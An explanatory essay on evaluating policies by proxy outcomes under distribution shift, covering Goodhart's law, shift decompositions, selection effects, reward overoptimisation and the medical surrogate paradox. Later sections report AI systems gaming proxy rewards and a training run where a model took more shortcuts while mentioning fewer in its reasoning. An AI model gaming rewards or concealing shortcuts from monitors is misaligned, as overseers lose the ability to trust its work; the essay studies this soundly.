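# Judging policies by proxy outcomes when the environment changes

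## What does it mean to judge a policy by a proxy, and what can change after testing?

A policy is a rule, learned or written, that determines what a system does based on what it observes. A hospital's protocol for admitting patients is a policy, and so is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that answers customers' questions. The people who build a policy want to know how good its results will be before they rely on it. Often they can't measure those results directly, because the results take years to appear or only close inspection by an expert would reveal them. So they compare policies using a measurement that is easier to obtain or available earlier, and that usually correlates with the results.

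The *true outcome*, written Y, is the result people care about. The *proxy*, written S, is a cheaper or earlier measurement that stands in for it; researchers in medicine and economics call it a surrogate. The *value* of a policy is the average true outcome it produces in a given environment, so the same policy can have different values in different environments. People build and test the policy in the *development environment*, then use it in the *deployment environment*. They judge the policy by a proxy when they average S in development and use that number to forecast the average Y in deployment. The forecast can be wrong because S is a poor stand-in for Y, because the two environments differ, or both.

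Suppose a company must release one of two versions of an assistant that answers customers' requests, policy A or policy B. The true outcome is whether an answer solved the customer's problem, but someone would have to follow up every case to find out. Instead, the company uses an automatic judge, a second language model with a list of criteria, to mark each answer pass or fail. A policy's score is the share of its answers that pass. The company and its numbers are invented.

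Using LLMs as judges is common. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes them as cheaper and faster than human grading, and cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. Agreement varies with the task and the expertise of the human raters. A judge can also be consistently wrong. The same paper cites two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Researchers usually validate a judge by its correlation or agreement with human ratings, but a good overall correlation can overstate the judge's reliability. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared human and model judges of text summaries and found that the summaries that were hard for the models to judge differed substantially from those that were hard for people. For the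 invented company, even human ratings would be a proxy, because a rater who likes an answer has not seen whether it solved anything.

### Goodhart's law and sampling error

Goodhart's law, the usual name for trouble with proxies, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply as a manageable step towards controlling inflation, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and other disturbances could have explained some general decline, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures governments had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney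 that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. It is easier to remember, but the 1975 wording is more useful for evaluation because it identifies what to check, which is the relationship between two quantities. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) likewise defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It separates four mechanisms, one of which requires only picking the highest of several noisy scores.

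These problems are separate from sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of cases. Suppose the judge passes 79% of policy A's answers to 1,000 development requests. The standard error, which measures how far such a share typically strays by chance, is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 1,000), or about 0.013. With 100,000 requests, it falls to about 0.0013. But the estimate approaches the average score in development. The average true outcome in development may differ from that score, and the average true outcome in deployment may differ from both.

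In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) makes the same distinction. Goodhart's law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, not spurious correlations. For example, sales of wedding rings might predict births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would probably be disappointed, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. A larger sample of ring sales would not have revealed this problem beforehand.

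A small model in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows the mechanism in algebra. A statistician fits a linear formula to unmanipulated historical data and publishes it. The people it later scores can inflate their inputs at a cost. If one input has weight β and raising it by *a* costs a person c·a²/2, the prediction rises by β·a and the person gains most by choosing a = β/c. The prediction is then too high by β²/c. With β = 0.5 and c = 1, the overstatement is 0.25 for everybody. More historical data would make the estimate of β more precise but would not reduce the overstatement. The remedy in the model is to lower the formula's intercept by exactly β²/c. This works because the statistician is assumed to know the cost of manipulation, which is a demanding assumption outside the model.

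A judge can also have a standing bias that nobody's behaviour caused. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that automatic judges comparing pairs of answers in leaderboard data systematically favoured whichever answer came second. More comparisons under the same protocol would not remove this bias either. It adds to the same gap between score and outcome, though strictly it is neither sampling error nor Goodhart's law.

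### Three kinds of shift

Prediction research usually starts with two kinds of change that can occur between testing and use. *Covariate shift* is a change in how often different cases occur, while outcomes for each kind of case stay the same. This would happen at the invented company if customers began to bring harder requests and the assistant handled each kind as well as before. *Concept shift* is a change in the expected outcome for the same case, or for the same proxy score. If the company rewrites its refund rules, an answer about refunds that solved the problem in March may fail for the same question in June.

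The two kinds of shift call for different repairs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts employment from demographic data. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, but it was only 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland could have more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict, in which case the model's builders can reweight the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland's population and refit. Or people with the same demographics could have different chances of a job in the two states. Then the old data may be of little help, and the builders have to collect new data in Maryland. Accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The second kind, concept shift, is harder to repair and seems to be more damaging. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable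 Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a survey of many real shifts in which concept shift was the main contributor to lost performance.

*Policy-induced shift* is a change in the data caused by the policy itself. Perdomo and colleagues gave the idea its standard form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), that the rate itself makes default more likely. Formally, the distribution of data depends on the deployed model's parameters θ and is written D(θ). A model that was best on the old data may not be best on D(θ). Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that this is more than Goodhart's law, because it can happen without anyone gaming anything. For example, when a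 navigation system sends enough drivers down the fastest road, that road stops being the fastest, even though no driver is trying to game the system.

Policy-induced shift overlaps with covariate and concept shift because it is defined by the cause of a change, while they are defined by what changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a system for sorting hospital patients by urgency that alters who arrives and when, while the link between symptoms and illness holds, so the policy causes covariate shift. When a school district predicts which pupils will fail to graduate and then spends money on them, it causes the concept shift it wants by changing the outcome for pupils with the same records.

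Most real changes in the data come partly from the deployed model and partly from other causes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the distribution at time t as (1 − α)·D(θ) + α·P. Here D(θ) is the distribution that the deployed model θ produces, P is the distribution that would have occurred regardless of the model, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on P. Both P and α may vary over time. Builders commonly respond to any shift by retraining on the latest data. In this setup, if the data do not react too strongly to the deployed model, retraining keeps up with P when it drifts slowly but can fail badly when P changes erratically.

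Policies that act over many steps have more places where something can change. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five: the starting situation, how the system observes its surroundings, the hardware or software that carries out the policy, how the surroundings respond to an action, and how rewards arise. They use "shift" only for a change in one of these mechanisms, so they don't count it as a shift when a policy wanders into unfamiliar situations, even though the data it meets have changed. In the benchmarks they reviewed and in their own experiments on small grid worlds, the ranking of learning methods depended on which of the five had changed, and no method was always best. A claim that a policy is robust therefore means little unless its builders state which change they tested.

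### The example in numbers

The company receives two kinds of requests, routine and hard. In development, 90% are routine and 10% are hard. In deployment, the split is half and half. The first two rows of the table give the assumed results for each kind of request, and the last two give weighted averages of those results.

| | A: score | A: true outcome | B: score | B: true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
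| Routine requests | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Hard requests | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Development (10% hard) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.746 |
| Deployment (50% hard) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Policy A's score in development, for instance, is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.79. On routine requests, the judge scores both policies accurately on average. On hard requests, it slightly overrates B and greatly overrates A, whose answers might be fluent and well organised without solving the customer's problem.

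A has a higher score than B in both environments, 0.79 to 0.75 in development and 0.75 to 0.71 in deployment. A also has the better true outcome in development, 0.76 to 0.746, so the company chose correctly for the conditions it tested. But B has the better true outcome in deployment, 0.69 to 0.60. If A and B are the only options, the company's *regret* in deployment, the value lost compared with the best policy for that environment, is 0.09.

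The reversal happens well before half the requests are hard. If h is the share of hard requests, A's value is 0.80 − 0.40h and B's is 0.76 − 0.14h. The two are equal at h = 0.04/0.26, or about 15%, compared with a share of 10% in development. The reversal doesn't show in the scores, because both scores fall by 0.10h and A's lead stays at 0.04 whatever the mix.

Running the judge again after release would not help much, because policy A's score falls only from 0.79 to 0.75 while its value falls from 0.76 to 0.60. Suppose also that the judge never fails an answer that solved the problem. Then a pass for policy A meant a solved problem in 0.76/0.79 of cases in development, about 96%, but in only 0.60/0.75 of cases in deployment, which is 80%. This change is only covariate shift relative to the requests, but it is concept shift relative to the score, since the same score now goes with a worse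 expected outcome. Cai and colleagues' method allows any summary of a case to replace the full description, and the diagnosis depends on the summary chosen.

Policy-induced shift would complicate the comparison further. Suppose customers with hard requests soon give up on A, so that only 30% of the requests it receives are hard, while B still receives 50%. A's value is then 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.68, almost level with B's 0.69. A's value has risen because customers it failed are no longer counted in the average, even though it handles neither kind of request better than before.

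### Splitting the error into three terms

The company's forecast for A was 0.79 and the result was 0.60. To see where the missing 0.19 went, write p(x) for the share of requests of kind x in development and q(x) for the share in deployment. Let s(x) be the policy's average score on that kind in development, m(x) its average true outcome there, and m′(x) its average true outcome on that kind in deployment. The true outcome in deployment minus the score in development is then exactly

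Σ p(x)·[m(x) − s(x)] + Σ [q(x) − p(x)]·m(x) + Σ q(x)·[m′(x) − m(x)].

The first sum is the proxy's error in development. The second is the effect of the change in the mix of cases, holding outcomes for each kind of case at their development level. The third is the effect of changes in outcomes within each kind of case. It is zero in the example because A and B handle each kind as well after release as before.

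| | Proxy's error in development | Changed mix | Changed outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −0.03 | −0.16 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Policy B | −0.004 | −0.056 | 0 | −0.06 |

If the error had been the same for both policies, it would not have affected the choice between them. But A's forecast was too high by 0.13 more than B's, so although A led by 0.04 in the score, B was actually ahead by 0.09.

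The last two terms have the same form as the standard decomposition in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which divides a change in a model's average loss into covariate shift and what it calls outcome shift. The first term is added because their method compares true performance before and after the shift, and a company that has only development scores does not know its true performance before the shift. Singh and colleagues also warn that a small change in the average can conceal a large one in some subgroup. Similarly, in the example, a 0.30 error on A's hard requests appears as only 0.03 in the development average, because only a tenth of the requests are hard.

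When the mix and the outcomes change together, the split between them depends on which change is applied first. Suppose A's true outcome on hard requests also falls in deployment, from 0.40 to 0.30. The formula above then attributes −0.16 to the mix and −0.05 to changed outcomes. If it changed the outcomes first, it would attribute −0.20 to the mix and −0.01 to changed outcomes. The total is −0.21 either way, so it is best to fix the order in advance and not to rely too heavily on the exact division. The formula also needs m(x) for every kind of request in deployment, but m(x) has no value for kinds that never occurred in development. Cai and colleagues deal with this by comparing outcomes only over cases common to both environments and giving the unfamiliar cases a separate term.

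A good correlation between score and outcome in development is evidence only about the first term. Suppose the judge again passes every answer that solved the problem. Its marks for policy A in development then agree with the truth 97% of the time and have a correlation of 0.92 with it, which would be good enough for most validation studies. The forecast is still wrong by 0.19, and 0.16 of that comes from a term that can't be estimated by comparing scores with outcomes in development.

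Even the first term is only loosely tied to correlation. A proxy that is exactly 0.10 below the true outcome in every case correlates with it perfectly but is still wrong by 0.10. Agreement on pass-or-fail marks is a little more informative, because the average error cannot exceed the rate of disagreement. In a test of legal question answering, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had people check an automatic judge's marks and found agreement on 88.3% of answers, which allows an average error of up to 11.7 percentage points. The actual error was 9.9 points. The judge marked 62.1% of the answers correct and the people marked 72.0% correct, mostly because the judge rejected answers that were accurate but underspecified. This judge was too harsh, unlike the invented judge, which was too lenient. The 11.7-point limit applies to the questions in that test, and a different mix of questions could raise it.

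## Why does picking the highest-scoring policy widen the gap?

A policy can rank first because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and usually both are partly true of the winner. Picking the highest-scoring policy therefore also selects for overrating. In the invented company's test, for example, policy A came first, and the judge overrated it by 0.03 but overrated policy B by only 0.004.

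### Four mechanisms

Garrabrant's essay listed four ways this can happen, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave each one a simple model. The *regressional* mechanism, just described, affects every imperfect proxy because a high score is partly noise. If the company tests a hundred versions of its assistant, the winner is probably better than average, but the judge has probably also overrated it.

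The *extremal* mechanism appears when a search reaches scores outside the range where anyone has compared the proxy with the outcome. For example, an anemometer may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who learned from ordinary days how readings relate to damage would then underestimate the damage at the highest readings.

In the *causal* mechanism, trying to exploit a relationship changes it. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building many windmills in one area slows the wind enough to make the model wrong, even if the planner understood the original relationship perfectly. A worse version in medicine is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the proxy but harms the patient.

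The *adversarial* mechanism requires other people with their own goals. In the usual example, a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. In the company's case, a supplier who knew the judge's criteria could tailor answers to them.

The regressional and extremal mechanisms require only selection, so they can make a forecast wrong even if deployment is identical to development. They enlarge the first of the three error terms, the proxy's error in development. In the causal and adversarial mechanisms, the policy or people's reactions to it change the environment. A reaction that comes after release appears in the other two terms, as a different mix of cases or different outcomes for the same cases.

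### How much of a high score is error?

The regressional case has an exact answer under simple assumptions. Write a policy's score as S = Y + E, where E is the proxy's error for that policy, and measure everything from the average over all the candidates. Suppose Y and E are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Then Y and E are interchangeable in the formula. If they add up to s, each contributes the same amount on average, so the expected true outcome of a policy that scores s above average is s/2. When the variances differ, the expected true outcome is

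s · Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(E)).

Suppose the true success rates of the company's versions and the judge's errors each have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The table shows what to expect of the top scorer.

| Versions tested | Top score, points above average | Its expected true outcome, points above average |
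|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 10.9 | 5.4 |

The gap between score and outcome grows from about 2 points to more than 5, although neither the judge nor the environment has changed. The true outcome also grows, so the company is still right to choose the top scorer. Its forecast is wrong, but it can correct that by halving the lead.

Ranking by raw score favours the versions the judge scores least reliably, so it can pick the wrong one. Suppose a version in an unfamiliar style scores 8 points above average, and the judge's error variance for that style is four times the variance of true outcomes. The version's expected true lead is 8 × 1/5 = 1.6 points. A version in a familiar style, with an error variance a quarter that of true outcomes, scores only 4 points above average but has an expected true lead of 4 × 4/5 = 3.2 points.

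Retesting the winner on fresh requests removes the part of E caused by sampling error, but not the part caused by a consistent bias in the judge.

### Heavy tails

The s/2 result does not require normal distributions, because the argument used only the fact that Y and E were independent and had the same distribution. But the distribution does affect how to interpret this average. A very high scorer is usually both fairly good and fairly lucky under normal distributions, whereas under heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common, either Y or E usually accounts for nearly the whole score. The top policy is then either excellent or ordinary with an enormous error, and s/2 is the average of those two possibilities.

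If the error has a heavier tail than the true outcome, high scores are mostly error. We can see why by comparing two policies whose true outcomes differ by one unit. To reach a given high score, the worse policy needs an error of size x, and the better one needs only x − 1. The table shows how many times more likely the better policy is to reach that score under three kinds of error: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with mean 1, and a power law whose density falls as x to the power −3.5.

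| Error the worse policy needs | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 245 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 12 | about 99,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With normally distributed error, a higher score is always stronger evidence that a policy is good. With exponential error, the evidence stops getting stronger as scores rise. With power-law error, a very high score is weaker evidence than a moderately high one, because an error of 12 is almost as likely as an error of 11.

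In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved what happens when only the top-scoring fraction α of candidates is kept and α shrinks. They assumed that true outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that errors are independent of them. With exponential error, the average true outcome reaches a plateau, and the correlation between score and outcome among the remaining candidates becomes exactly zero. They call this weak Goodhart, because further selection neither improves nor worsens the average outcome. With power-law error, the average true outcome rises, then falls sharply to the level that random selection would give. During the fall, score and outcome are negatively correlated among the top scorers, which they call strong Goodhart.

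They also estimate how selective it is safe to be. Let ρ be the correlation between score and outcome over all candidates, and α the fraction of candidates selected. If the error has thick tails, problems can begin when α falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1). That is roughly the top half of candidates for ρ = 0.9 and the top 14% for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If outcome and error are both normal, the limit at ρ = 0.99 is around one candidate in 50 billion. The same validation result can therefore justify almost no selection or almost unlimited selection, depending on the tails of the distributions, which an ordinary validation study hardly samples.

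The √(1/ρ² − 1) rule does not always hold, even for power laws. When the outcome and the error both follow power laws and the outcome has the heavier tail, the score becomes a better guide to the outcome as selection tightens. When the error's tail is much heavier, strong Goodhart appears, but possibly only under very tight selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, with an error 1/256 as variable as the outcome, it began only when selection narrowed to about the top one in four million.

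### When the error depends on the outcome

If the error is independent of the outcome, a better policy can pass a given threshold with a less favorable error, so the policies that pass are on average at least as good as a random pick. Strict selection can lose the gains of mild selection, but it can do worse on average than no selection only if the error depends on the outcome.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and defines the regimes by where the true outcome ends up. Its definition of "strong" is stricter than the 2024 paper's, so evenly spread outcomes with independent power-law error are strong under the 2024 definition but weak under the 2025 one.

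| Regime | True outcome as selection tightens | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Keeps rising, although score and outcome lose their correlation among top scorers | Normal outcome and normal error, independent or not |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed outcome and independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed outcome and heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the outcome is worse |

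When the true outcome Y and the error E are jointly normal, dependence between them changes only the rate of improvement. If c is their covariance, the expected true outcome grows in proportion to the score threshold, with coefficient (Var(Y) + c) / (Var(Y) + Var(E) + 2c). With Var(Y) = 4 and Var(E) = 1, the coefficient is 0.8 when c = 0 and about 0.71 when c = 1. It reaches 1 when c = −1, because the error then tends to lower the scores of better policies, so a policy needs a better outcome to get the same score. The coefficient is always positive if the outcome varies more than the error, as Majka and El-Mhamdi assume.

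The strong case is an artificial construction in which very large errors occur almost only when the outcome is close to its minimum of zero. The expected outcome then shrinks as 1/m^(b−1), where m is the score threshold and a larger b means the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the expected outcome by four when b = 3 and by eight when b = 4. A lighter tail therefore reduces the expected outcome more, the reverse of the independent case, because an error of a given size then requires an even worse outcome.

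El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more troubling case, in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the true outcome. Only the tail of the error differs, and it is thickest where the true outcome is worst. As selection on the proxy tightens, the expected true outcome falls without limit. A validation study that checked the mean and variance of the proxy's error separately for good and bad policies would not detect the problem.

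Little is known about how often real proxies look like this. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in applications.

### Algorithms that change their own data

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that deployment itself can produce heavy tails. Developers usually test an algorithm on a fixed set of data, which leaves out any shift the policy causes. Even an algorithm that learns nothing after release can cause such a shift; for example, a fixed recommender can change what its users want. If the algorithm's output feeds back into its input, small misjudgements can compound, and such feedback loops are a known source of power laws.

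A simulated recommender shows how picking the highest-scoring policy can widen the gap between predicted and actual outcomes. Each item is a number, and the user is happiest with items close to their current taste, which drifts towards whatever they have already consumed. The designers know the user's original taste but greatly underestimate the drift. They try 100,000 values of the algorithm's one adjustable setting and choose the value with the highest predicted satisfaction over 100 recommendations. Across these values, predicted and actual satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The chosen value has a predicted satisfaction of 61,099 but an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best available value would have achieved 56,539.

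El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation only suggestive, which seems right. Their satisfaction formula gives up to 100,000 points for a perfect match in a single round and only about 100 for a miss of 0.1, so extreme values were likely from the start. They also note that their theorems don't strictly apply to deployed algorithms, because the goal and the error are probably not independent there. Still, the designers in the simulation made one mistake, misjudging how easily people change, and a test on a fixed set of users could not have revealed it.

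### The turning point in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more of a numerical reward, which is nearly always a proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models against a reward model, a network that scores answers, and treated a separate "gold standard" reward as the truth. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes how, in these experiments, the true reward typically rose, peaked and then fell as the language model moved away from its original behaviour, while the proxy kept improving. The decline was gentler with larger reward models and more training data. This decline is one reason developers limit how far a policy may move during training.

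Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same curve in small artificial environments such as grid worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They made their proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward, so the percentage depends on the blends they chose and doesn't estimate how often this happens in real systems. Their explanation of why the true reward starts to fall applies more generally.

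We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Using these frequencies as coordinates makes each policy a point, and together the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a face of the shape, and then along the face.

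A two-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the proxy increases fastest due east and the true reward increases fastest 60° north of east. Each step east adds 1 to the proxy and cos 60° = 0.5 to the true reward. Then the policy reaches a wall that runs 60° south of east. It can't go further east, but each step along the wall in that direction still adds 0.5 to the proxy. The true reward's direction is 120° away, so each step changes the true reward by cos 120° = −0.5. The proxy is as imperfect as it was before, but the policy can no longer raise it in a way that also raises the true reward.

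If the wall had turned the path by less than 30°, the true reward would have kept rising. When the angle between the two rewards is smaller, the path can turn more sharply before the true reward starts to fall. As training goes on, the path turns further from the proxy's direction and each step gains less, so harm becomes more likely.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy's gain per step falls below sin θ times its gain when nothing is in the way. In the flat example, sin 60° is about 0.87 and the gain drops from 1 to 0.5, so training stops at the wall. The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed θ is too small.

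Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers therefore need a fixed limit on how hard they optimise. They also think strong Goodhart is plausibly the default, but the theorems they rely on don't establish that. Those theorems give benign, weak or strong results depending on tails and dependence that nobody has measured for such systems. Their claim about the breaking point is harder to dismiss, because the stopping rule works only for someone who can bound θ, and a reliable bound probably requires at least some measurements of the true reward.

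### Two failures from 2026

Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on an answer's citations, legal jargon and length, but not on whether it was correct. During training, this proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none) stayed near zero.

The true reward stayed flat even though the share of 320 test questions answered correctly fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. This drop occurred because the share of responses containing an answer in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The trained model's true reward was near zero because it had mostly stopped answering, whereas an untrained model that guesses has a true reward near zero because its right and wrong answers roughly cancel out. Even the true reward therefore depended on a choice about how to score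 responses without an answer.

Response length seems to be responsible. The model had a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response and had to put its answer at the end. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Before training, responses averaged 107 words, so a longer one could still include an answer. During training, responses grew until legal-sounding text filled the limit and the answer was cut off. This is the extremal mechanism, and the token limit acted as one of Karwowski and colleagues' walls.

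Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but that rests on about 35 answers. The reward also had no connection to correctness, which made failure likely. Few people would choose such a reward, so the experiment is better evidence of how a proxy can diverge from its goal than of how often that happens.

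The second failure comes from Google, which published Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and a longer technical report in October. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. The run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, which it produces before answering. Over the course of training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

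Here the proxy was what the model wrote about its shortcuts, and the true outcome was whether it took them. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got somewhat worse. If the 26% fairly measures the overall growth in shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. This is the causal mechanism, because training acted directly on the measurement. In a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. One comparison between small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. This could make such comparisons depend less on single runs.

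*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a result is more reassuring if the testers examined the models' work and not only what the models wrote about it. Google found the unmentioned shortcuts because it had looked at the solutions.

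## Can a proxy improve while the real outcome gets worse?

Besides exaggerating the benefits of a good policy, a proxy can make a harmful policy look beneficial. This happens in the *surrogate paradox*, where a treatment improves a proxy that is positively associated with the true outcome but makes the true outcome worse on average. Most research on the paradox comes from medicine, where a treatment is a policy with a simple rule (give this drug to every patient who qualifies) and a randomised trial can measure its effect directly.

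A proxy can mislead without producing the surrogate paradox, which requires that the treatment cause harm. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes two drugs that American regulators approved based on a proxy. Jardiance lowered blood glucose in people with type 2 diabetes, and later results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. Aducanumab, which its manufacturer later withdrew, reduced visible plaque in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease but had no effect on how the patients fared.

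### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known case involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these patients have a higher risk of cardiac death. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them prevented deaths.

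The investigators recruited patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Each patient first tried the drugs, and only those who responded well on the proxy, meaning that a drug suppressed their extra beats, entered the randomised comparison. About 75% of recruits had entered the comparison by late March 1989.

In the part of the trial that tested encainide and flecainide, 755 patients received one of the drugs and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped this part early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. The table shows the deaths after an average of ten months.

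| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

These totals, which Journal Watch (1991) also gives, put the death rate at 8.3% for patients on a drug and 3.5% for those on placebo, a ratio of 2.4. The more familiar ratio of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) comes from a preliminary count of 56 deaths among 730 patients on a drug and 22 among 725 on placebo.

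The number of extra beats does not show how damaged heart tissue will conduct the next one. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) explains that flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart. In tissue that is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm, even if the drug has removed most of the extra beats. This is plausible, but the trial's investigators called the mechanism unknown in their final report. They also found that non-fatal events such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so tracking more early warning signs might not have helped.

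A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial after the other two were dropped. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later report on the choice of drugs, reports that the investigators stopped testing it early too, because patients on moricizine had too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit was unlikely.

The result may not apply to everyone with heart disease. Karakasis and colleagues point out that most of the trial's patients had weakened hearts, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. They cite an observational study of 3,445 patients on flecainide and similar drugs. Among those with obstructed coronary arteries, the rate of bad outcomes was 3.8 times that of patients on the drug sotalol. Mortality was no higher among selected patients whose arteries were not obstructed. Doctors chose which drug each patient received,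 so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial. Still, it suggests that a proxy can mislead for some groups of patients but not others.

### Prentice's criterion and three routes to the paradox

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for proxies. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe it as a regression that predicts the true outcome from both the treatment and the proxy. The proxy passes if the treatment's coefficient disappears, so that

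E(Y | S, treatment) = E(Y | S).

In other words, once we know a patient's proxy value, it makes no difference to the forecast whether the patient had the treatment.

Three hypothetical drugs show how the paradox can arise and what this criterion detects. All three make the heartbeat more regular, and among untreated patients, those with more regular heartbeats die less often.

First, a policy can improve the proxy while a separate effect harms the real outcome. Without the drug, 20% of patients have a regular heartbeat and 3% of them die, compared with 6% of the rest. The drug raises the share with a regular heartbeat to 80%, but a side effect adds 4 percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

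Confounding can also produce the paradox. Suppose half of the patients are robust, with regular heartbeats and a 2% risk of death, and half are frail, with irregular heartbeats and an 8% risk. Regular heartbeats are associated with survival only because the patients who have them are robust. A drug that makes every heartbeat regular doesn't make frail patients robust. Suppose also that forcing frail patients' hearts into a regular rhythm raises their risk of death from 8% to 9%.

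Finally, a positive association may not hold throughout the proxy's range. Suppose the risk of death is 9% for patients with many extra beats, 3% for those with a few and 5% for those with none. Without the drug, these groups make up 30%, 50% and 20% of patients. The drug moves 30% of all patients from a few extra beats to none, which raises the overall risk of death from 5.2% to 5.8%. Patients with fewer extra beats still die less often on the whole, because the risk is so high for those with many, but the drug doesn't help that high-risk group.

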